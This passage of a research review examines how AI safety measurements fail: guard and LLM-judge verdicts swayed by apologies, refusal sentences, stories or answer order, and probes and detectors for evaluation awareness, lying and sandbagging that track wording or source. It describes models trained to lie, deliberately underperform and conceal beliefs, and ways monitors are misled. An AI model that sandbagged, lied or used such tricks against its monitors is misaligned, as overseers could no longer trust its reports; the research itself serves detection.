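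But these guards used thresholds set on chat prompts. When Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds so that each guard flagged one of 71 harmless robot instructions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the least explicit instructions and 84% of the middle ones, and WildGuard flagged 33% and 53%. Much of the failure at the middle level therefore came from the thresholds.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the annotators flagged 10% of the harmless controls and the guards flagged none. At a looser threshold, WildGuard flagged five of the 51 controls, about the same share as the annotators, and was about as good as they were at recognising implied harm. At that threshold, only 13% of π0.5's runs with the least explicit instructions ended with the task done and no flag. The other guards did worse, though, and an operator might not accept a false-positive rate of about 10%.

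Karne and Balaji also trained probes on the robot models and on the language and vision-language models they were built from. In the models that had not yet had robot training, the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the probes tracked intent, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.97 even on the least explicit instructions.

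After robot training, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on the least explicit instructions and by 0.03 to 0.14 on the most explicit ones. All the models received the same instructions, so differences in the text can't explain the fall. But robot training may have made the words harder to recover from the activations, rather than removing information about harm. Testing the probes on harmful and harmless instructions with matched vocabulary would help distinguish these possibilities.

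## LLM judges that score style as safety

Researchers often use LLM judges to produce the safety scores they publish, such as the share of attacks that succeed against a model or how often one model's responses are safer than another's. A judge that makes the same mistakes about every model may still rank the models correctly. But models differ in how often they apologise, how much they write and whether they cite sources. A judge whose scores depend on these habits can make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

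### Five changes that shouldn't affect safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. The judges chose the safer response, or called a tie, in 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

The researchers tested five artifacts, which are superficial features with no bearing on safety. These were an apology at the start of a response, a fake source, a closing offer of more help, a wordier phrasing with the same meaning, and whether the response came first or second.

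In the tie test, a judge compares a response with a copy of itself that contains the artifact, so the right answer is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage the original wins. The win-rate test uses pairs of real responses from two models. The researchers add the artifact to all of one model's responses and measure the change in its win rate, in percentage points. The table shows seven of the judges. Positive numbers favour the apology or the first response.

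| Judge | Apology: tie test | Apology: win-rate test | Position: tie test | Position: win-rate test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | +5 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −11 | −29 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −1 | −16 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +9 | +18 | 71% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | +13 | 62% |
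| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 62% |

The tie test exaggerates the practical effect of apologies because the two texts don't differ in safety, so even a weak preference for apologies decides the result. Suppose an apology adds half a point to a judge's score. The apologetic copy then wins every comparison in the tie test, for a score of +100. But if the score gaps between real responses are spread evenly from −5 to +5 points, adding an apology to one response in each pair changes the winner in only 5% of pairs.

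The 15-point shift for GPT-4 Turbo may also overstate the effect on ordinary comparisons, because the researchers added an apology to every response from one model and to none from the other. If one model apologised in 60% of its responses and the other in 20%, the effect might be closer to 6 points, which could still reverse a close comparison. Random variation can't explain the 15-point shift, because repeating the same comparisons changed 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's votes but moved win rates by less than one point.

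The tie test often understates position bias. Seven of the 11 judges showed a larger position bias on real pairs than on identical texts, perhaps because identical texts are easy to recognise as a tie. The other artifacts had smaller effects. A fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, while wordiness and the closing offer changed them by at most about 2 points.

### Agreement with people

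Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels, but a judge that only detects apologies will pass if most of the safe responses contain one.

In this study, Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with people but still favoured apologies, while apologies barely affected Command R Plus's verdicts, which tied for the lowest agreement. Command R Plus may not have been a better judge of safety, because a judge that called ties too readily would also do well in the tie test and agree less often with people.

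A judge that agrees closely with people on one dataset may not do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from several models under attack, and the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. These responses were harder to judge than average, because another judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, while people considered only 1,437 harmful. But reported attack success rates are calculated from the number of flagged responses, so responses wrongly flagged as harmful inflate them.

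### Juries of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries of models that decide by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these models for their agreement with people, their robustness and their opposing position biases. The jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than most single judges, and its agreement with people was 70%, close to the best judge's 71%. But apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

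The individual jurors' results suggest why. None of the three disfavours apologies in the win-rate test, so their apology biases can't cancel. The position biases of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet roughly cancel, but when those two disagree, Command R Plus casts the deciding vote, and it favours the first response by 13 points. The researchers also chose the jurors based on these same tests, so the jury may do worse on new data. Running a single judge on both orders and averaging the results removes position bias without a jury, but takes twice as many calls.

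### Newer judges

These 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two older judges with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on general answer quality, not safety. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for any of the 2026 judges, after subtracting the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

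The newer judges still showed other biases. They reacted at least as strongly as the older ones to emotional tone and fake citations, and all five judges tended to penalise the better answer when it contained padding. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and an invented citation is a good reason to doubt it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, but it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against generalising from the result.

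The best recent evidence on safety judgements comes from Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*. They added one of several fixed passages before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the reply itself. The flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that changed. The table shows the two additions with the largest effects on harmful replies, and how often each judge gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated inputs.

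| Judge | Inconsistent on repetition | Refusal sentence added: flipped | Educational preface added: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Refusal sentences can mislead prompted judges as well as trained guard models, though most of the judges' verdicts hardly changed. The general instructions already told GPT-4o-mini to grade content, not tone, and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. Shorter instructions to grade only specific, actionable harmful content worked much better. They don't seem to have simply made the judge flag everything, because additions that made refusals sound dangerous flipped at most 2.3% of its verdicts, compared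 with 1.9% under the general instructions.

A refusal sentence or an educational preface arguably makes a new claim, so adding one changes more than style. Additions that changed only the tone had smaller effects, flipping about 2% of verdicts for Llama Guard 4 and for GPT-4o-mini with general instructions, and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 sampled flips as errors by the judge and attributed the other ten to wrong labels in the original benchmark.

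The errors affected some models more than others. With the refusal sentence added, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 39% of harmful replies from Vicuna, an open model, but on 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding the sentence would therefore improve Vicuna's apparent safety the most. However, Zhou and colleagues couldn't establish that the additions changed the safety ranking, because the four models' scores were too close to rank reliably even without them.

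### The same answer as a list, a news report or a story

A judge may also respond to the style of a whole answer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety classifiers that researchers use as judges. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, each as a bullet-point list, a formal news report and a story.

People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports. The table gives the share of harmful responses each judge missed, followed by the share of harmless ones it flagged.

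| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Bullet points made little difference, and the news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier. Stories had the largest effect, as narratives did for Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probe. Three of the judges missed more harmful stories and flagged fewer harmless ones, so the style seems to have moved their verdicts towards "safe" in general. Llama Guard 3's verdicts moved slightly towards "unsafe".

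WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because three fewer false alarms partly offset the five additional harmful responses it missed. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. The human check is good evidence that the correct labels stayed the same, but a yes-or-no label can't show whether a story left out detail and became more borderline. In a separate adversarial test, Eiras and colleagues found that adding deceptive text could make one of the four judges miss every harmful response.

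### Verdicts that should change but don't

All these tests check whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only irrelevant features change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also tested judges on responses rewritten so that the correct label changed. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety, four judges gave the expected verdict on an average of 50% of these rewrites, compared with 83% when the responses were repeated unchanged. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten original responses.

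Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, studied this failure on a larger scale, testing ten general-purpose models and three safety-specific ones. They first added an explanation of an unfamiliar term in the request while keeping the definition of safety the same, then changed the definition.

The explanations helped when the terms were new. On 194 English prompts that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, they raised the judges' F1 by an average of 0.06, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations did not consistently help, and the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. Keeping a verdict isn't necessarily a failure, since the judges may already have known the terms and a correct verdict should stay the same after an explanation.

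Changing the definitions is a better test because it changes the correct answers. The standard definition covers five kinds of harmful content but treats neutral information about most of them as safe. Variant A makes everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. Variant B makes any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including neutral information. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed more than 15%.

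Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning had almost no effect on most of the judges. Leaving out the standard definition hardly changed their accuracy either, so the rewording may have had little effect because the judges made little use of the definition.

Alloula and colleagues suspected that safety training had given the judges a fixed idea of what is unsafe. To test this, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety. When the definitions changed, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts on the multilingual prompts as they had with the safety labels. The table shows average balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracy on each of the two classes, so 50% is chance. In each cell, the first figure is for safety labels and the second is for neutral ones.

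| Texts judged | Standard definition | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 67.2% → 68.1% | 57.5% → 68.1% | 54.1% → 55.9% |
| Multilingual prompts with responses | 72.6% → 70.8% | 68.9% → 69.3% | 68.4% → 49.4% |
| Prompts with new terms | 66.4% → 67.5% | 62.5% → 64.3% | 63.4% → 62.9% |
| Prompts with new terms, with responses | 65.7% → 63.8% | 66.8% → 69.0% | 62.1% → 69.4% |
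| SORRY-Bench responses | 78.2% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 82.7% | 73.2% → 76.9% |

On SORRY-Bench, the variants instead changed which two of its four types of request a model should refuse.

Changing more verdicts did not always improve accuracy. Neutral labels eliminated the drop in accuracy that variant A caused on the multilingual prompts, but they barely helped with variant B and reduced accuracy to chance when the judges also read the responses. Variant A didn't lower accuracy in two of the five tests. The neutral instructions also assigned each kind of content directly to a category, while the safety instructions first divided it into low and high severity. Simpler rules may therefore explain some of the improvement.

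When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts on agent records, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning flipped at most about 10% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge tested, it flipped none beyond that variation. These numbers suggest that judges can mostly tell the two kinds of change apart, although Weng and colleagues conclude that they can't.

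The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A more lenient policy requires a judge to raise its threshold for everything, while Alloula and colleagues' variants reverse the treatment of particular subjects. The agent records also included an unusually high share of ambiguous cases, where verdicts should be easier to change. Even when verdicts shift in the right direction overall, the judge may have changed them on the wrong records.

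Most of the judges could follow a new definition of "unsafe" that was unrelated to real harms. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, they correctly classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did significantly worse. A company might want a guard whose policy is hard to change, but such a guard is a poor choice for judging texts under a different policy.

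An educational preface swayed Llama Guard 4, yet the model often failed to apply a simple new definition. In these tests, gpt-oss-safeguard avoided both problems.

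## Probes for deception and for awareness of being tested

A person can usually label a harmful request by reading it. Deception and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) are harder to label because they depend on what the model believes or infers, which the text may not show. Under a definition common in this research, a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. The same sentence could be an honest mistake or a line spoken in character. Evaluation awareness might not affect the output at all.

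Researchers can't directly observe deception or test awareness in a model, so they label the circumstances instead. They compare benchmark questions with messages from real users, or answers from a model told to lie with answers from a model told to be honest. The two groups also differ in format, prompt or author, so a probe can separate them by source, as the prompt-attack filters did.

### Crossing format with purpose

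Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's purpose from its format.

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
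| Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Opening user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The probes are logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token. The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark-format evaluation prompts and the casual deployment prompts, and the paired probe was trained on all four sets. The next table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as evaluation.

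| Probe | Benchmark format, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark format, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed format almost perfectly. Devbunova matched the lengths of the probe's two training sets, so length can't explain how it separated them. Formality doesn't seem to matter either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none as evaluation.

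It is less clear that the standard probe was wrong about the model. The labels record where a prompt came from, not what the model could infer from it. A user's question rewritten with four answer options looks like a test, while a single opening line from the MuTual benchmark doesn't, so a model judging from the text alone would reasonably make the same "mistakes" as the probe.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly whether Devbunova's prompts were evaluations. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491 and also classified mostly by format. The standard probe might therefore reflect what the model would conclude, even though it is wrong about where the prompts came from. Devbunova's experiment shows that a probe trained this way can't distinguish recognising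 a test from recognising a layout, but she doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned context independently of format. But each of the four sets has its own source or rewriter, and a random split puts all four sets in both the training and test data. The probe could have learned to group MuTual with the benchmark questions, and ShareGPT with DeepSeek's rewrites, without finding anything that the two sets in each group share.

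A linear probe can easily learn which of the four prompt sources belong to which class. A flat boundary can divide four points that don't lie in one plane into any two groups, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the prompts from each source form a compact cluster, a probe can learn almost any grouping of the sources. One could check this by training a probe on an arbitrary grouping, with benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts in one class and the remaining two sets in the other. If that probe did equally well, the paired probe's accuracy would not be evidence that it had learned context.

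Length remains a cue, because the casual evaluation prompts are shorter than the rest. DeepSeek's rewrites also cover the same topics as the ShareGPT messages they came from, and both are labelled "deployment", so the probe could have recognised topics from training unless the split kept each message with its rewrite.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and both classified every prompt as deployment. She takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. But AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks, so under the rule used to label the training data, all 920 prompts are evaluations. The paired probe correctly classified all casual evaluation prompts from a source in its training data but none from two new sources. A harmful request from AdvBench may look like something a real user would write, but the same is true of a line from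 MuTual. The paired probe therefore probably learned to recognise sources.

### The wording that defines a direction

Another way to control format is to keep the task the same and change only the text around it. A common method works like this:

1. Add text that presents the tasks as an evaluation, and separately add text that presents them as ordinary use.
2. Average the model's activations for each version, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction at each layer.
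3. Score a separate set of labelled prompts by how far their activations lie along that direction, and compute the AUROC at each layer.
4. Report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5|.

The researcher still has to choose the added text. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, he scored four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and calculated the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

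The correlation with model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher could conclude that larger models are either more aware or less aware of being tested, depending on the wording. Changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

With only four models, correlations of both signs could easily arise by chance. But when Noël recalculated each pair's trend on separate halves of the test prompts, the two halves largely agreed (a reliability of 0.874), so each trend is a stable result of that wording on those models. Correlations across six sizes of Qwen3 also had both signs, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999. Most pairs gave a positive correlation in every model family he tested this way, so the wording doesn't make the result completely arbitrary.

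The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. For different pairs of framings, the similarity was 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to estimate how reliably the scores compare models:

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_res/(k × n))

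Here k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. V_m is the variance between models, V_mw measures how differently the models respond to each framing, V_mi measures how differently they respond to test prompts, and V_res is the remaining variance. R would be 1 if differences in score depended only on the models.

With one framing pair and one block of prompts, R was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that V_mw is nearly 50 times V_m. Unlimited framings with the same test prompts would raise R to 0.541.

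Noël suggests about nine framings for an R of 0.80, but this assumes the models differ as much as published scores indicate. With the variance he measured, the formula requires about 190 framings, even with unlimited test prompts. Both numbers are rough because four models provide little information about V_m. In his other model families, R for a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

### A test set that words can separate

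A simpler problem with the 400 prompts used for scoring is that the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted how often each word appeared separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other.

This affects another result from Nayan and colleagues. They rewrote prompts from the same set, which disrupted the models' own answers, but their trained probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the models have an internal representation of evaluation that survives changes in wording. The probes may instead have used vocabulary that the rewriting left in place. Running the word-count classifier on the rewritten prompts would show how much of that vocabulary remained.

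Taking the best layer and ignoring the sign also gives meaningless directions a positive score. Noël measured this using data from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He randomly reversed the two labels within each pair of examples before averaging, which removes any consistent meaning from the direction. For four Qwen2.5 models, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

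Manek had also found that the layer with the clearest signal shifts as models get larger. Noël found that this layer is hard to identify, because drawing a new sample of test prompts typically moved it across 26% of the model's layers. He also checked a trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues had reported for 15 models. Its correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after he corrected for choosing the best layer, but he couldn't run the check with reversed labels on those models.

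### Probes that detect an instruction to lie

Many deception probes also get their labels from prompts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Each training example gives the model one of these instructions, then a factual statement as its reply. The statement is the same under both instructions, and they left its last words out of the training data, so the probe has to use some trace of the instruction in the activations rather than the truth of the statement.

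Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content.

But the statements are identical in both classes, so the probes can't use them to tell the classes apart. The probes would give much the same result if they detected the wording of the instruction or the role it assigns. This is a serious possibility, given how much Noël's directions depend on wording.

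The standard pair of instructions produced a probe with an AUROC of only 0.374 on a set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down certain information. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged harmless fiction. These errors would make sense if the probe responded partly to role-play or to a conflict with the assigned role.

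Natarajan and colleagues propose matching probes to particular kinds of deception. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the single alternative that did best on validation data reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they chose using the test results, so that figure is an upper limit. On synthetic data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

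### Changing the style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception probes still work when the writing style changes. Probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text, but their performance collapsed across eight new styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and formal academic prose. Paper Notes' summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the averages.

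| Training data | Test styles | 4B model: mean AUROC | 27B model: mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | All eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary text and four styles | The other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The repair worked on styles absent from the training data, which is much stronger evidence than success on a random split of familiar styles would be. The result also suggests that the larger model did poorly because of narrow training data, not because of its size. The original probe's average of 0.485 doesn't necessarily mean it performed at chance in every style, since high scores in some styles could have offset reversed rankings in others.

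However, the labels still come from instructions to be honest or to lie. According to Paper Notes, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive might not be, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. If 29% were mislabelled in this way, a probe that detected every real lie but scored the mislabelled answers like the honest ones would have an AUROC of about 0.86, because the mislabelled answers would rank above the honest ones only half the time. The actual probes reached at least 0.998, so they must have been detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. Varied training makes that detection robust to style, but it doesn't make the probes detect lying itself.

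Kumar also found that probes trained on one kind of deception transferred poorly to others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that this may happen because the directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training source.

### Deceptive and honest text from different models

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) tested classifiers meant to detect sandbagging from only the model's written answers, converted into embeddings (vectors that represent text). Recall was 89% (95% confidence interval 82–94%) when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% (0–8%) when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

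Models differ recognisably in phrasing, length and layout. If most of the deceptive answers come from model A and most of the honest ones from model B, a classifier can score well by recognising A's style. Using the same model for both classes removes that cue and keeps the difference in honesty.

The low recall could mean that the classifier had learned model identity, but new data could also have shifted its scores below the threshold. Lin and colleagues got much clearer evidence from a second control, in which the classifiers separated one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy. There was no deception to detect, so the classifiers must have been using differences between the models.

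The researchers found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust reviews the work of one they don't. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious (the correlation was −0.66). Sandbagging produces wrong answers, so this monitor can catch it, but it will also rate honest errors as suspicious. A fair test would compare deliberate errors with honest errors on questions of similar difficulty.

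*Same Question, Different Lies* describes an alternative called cross-context consistency, which means asking a model the same question in several ways and measuring how much its answers differ. A model that lacks an ability should be confused in a consistent way, while one that is pretending to lack it has to choose how to look weak each time. The method caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. It needs no training data, so it can't learn one model's style as a sign of deception. But it depends on honest confusion being more consistent than pretence, which may not hold for every model or kind of question.

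### Training on a model's own lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in authorship by training models to detect their own lies. Working with Anthropic, they produced about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In a typical setting, they asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure, for example with the model acting as a company's press officer. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case using the correct answer and other background information. This review changed about 25% of the original labels.

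The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help. Variety did help in Kumar's experiment, but there the new examples differed in style and kept the same instruction to lie, while here they involved different behaviour.

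Detectors transferred to deception that resembled their training examples on the surface. One trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, and both behaviors involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a detector for sycophancy (agreeing with a user against one's own stated belief) may simply learn patterns of agreement.

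Using the model's own answers also leaves differences between the honest and deceptive prompts. In one chess example, the honest system prompt described a strong player, while the deceptive one threatened the model with shutdown if it played too well. A detector that saw the whole conversation could learn to recognise the threat. In some settings the system prompt told the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for anyone who can read the prompt.

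The labels might be wrong as well. A model playing a press officer may take on different beliefs along with the role, in which case a contradiction between its two answers isn't a lie. In another case, a star beside one option led a model to choose it, and the model justified the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie, but the model may not have had access to the real cause of its choice.

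### Test models with verified beliefs

Researchers can avoid pressure prompts by training a model to keep a secret, but they then have to show that it is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say so by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of such test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

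The researchers built 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent citations or do badly at maths on purpose. Each model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

They also tested the beliefs indirectly. When asked to translate a user's sentence into French, the model with the female secret used feminine word forms. On new tasks like this, the gender models built on the newer Qwen model relied on the trained belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older one. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

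Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is their version of the instruction-based probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its activations at the "yes" or "no". Its training data include liars that confess and liars that deny it, so "no" can't serve as proof of honesty.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers.
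- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt.

The researchers first tested the detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. System prompts told each model to lie or to be honest about trivia. The researchers used 64 prompts of each kind, none of which they had used to tune the detectors, and included only questions the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Because the test used many prompts, this trend depends less on their wording than it would with a single prompt. It could still depend on the prompts used to train the probes, and some role-play prompts may change what a model believes.

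The next table compares lies told on instruction with lies told by the 13 trained models. All figures are medians, and chance is 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed → trained | AUROC: instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained models' answers about equally well, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher balanced accuracy probably comes from its threshold. The researchers set all three thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca answers, and the Apollo probe's scores on the trained models evidently fell on the wrong side of its threshold. A threshold error also inflated a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive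 rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code didn't set the threshold as described, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

To find out whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers also gave models the gender secrets in system prompts. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably explains its poor result on the fine-tuned models. The other two detectors were near chance even with the system prompts, which suggests they don't work well on this kind of lie.

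This design removes several confounds. Each trained model produces both the lies and the honest answers, and no system prompt tells it to lie. The questions it answers honestly have the same form as those it lies about, such as whether it knows the user's age instead of the user's gender. The subjects still differ, which could affect the scores, but the detectors trained on other material, so they could not have learned which subjects go with lies.

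The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far above the other detectors. But it reads the same kind of reasoning that the researchers used to confirm the models' beliefs, which gives it an advantage in this test. Some bias of this sort is hard to avoid, because a test can include a lie only if some method already reveals what the model believes.

How Cooney and colleagues instilled the beliefs might also matter. They had a model act out each secret under a system prompt, then trained the test models on edited versions of its answers. A model that learned to lie in some other way might have quite different activations.

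## Tracing behaviour to training data by shared words

When a model gives dangerous advice or flatters its users, developers can use training data attribution to look for the training examples responsible and remove them. But attribution can rank an example highly just because it shares words with the model's answer.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tried this on jailbreak data. They mixed 97 unsafe answers from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, into about 41,700 harmless examples and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. They then ranked every example by how closely its effect on the model's weights matched that of known unsafe answers. The top 100 contained 51 of the 97, compared with 46 for the guard model WildGuard.

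Ranking examples against the model's own unsafe answers worked less well, because long answers consist mostly of harmless words. Pan and colleagues instead used a small set of unsafe training examples that Llama Guard 3 had flagged and people had confirmed.

### How influence functions score an example

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of example z is

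I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The terms are:

- θ is the trained model's weights, and L(z, θ) is its loss on example z.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move, given the rest of the training data.
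- φ(θ) measures the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of a particular answer, and ∇φ(θ) is its gradient.

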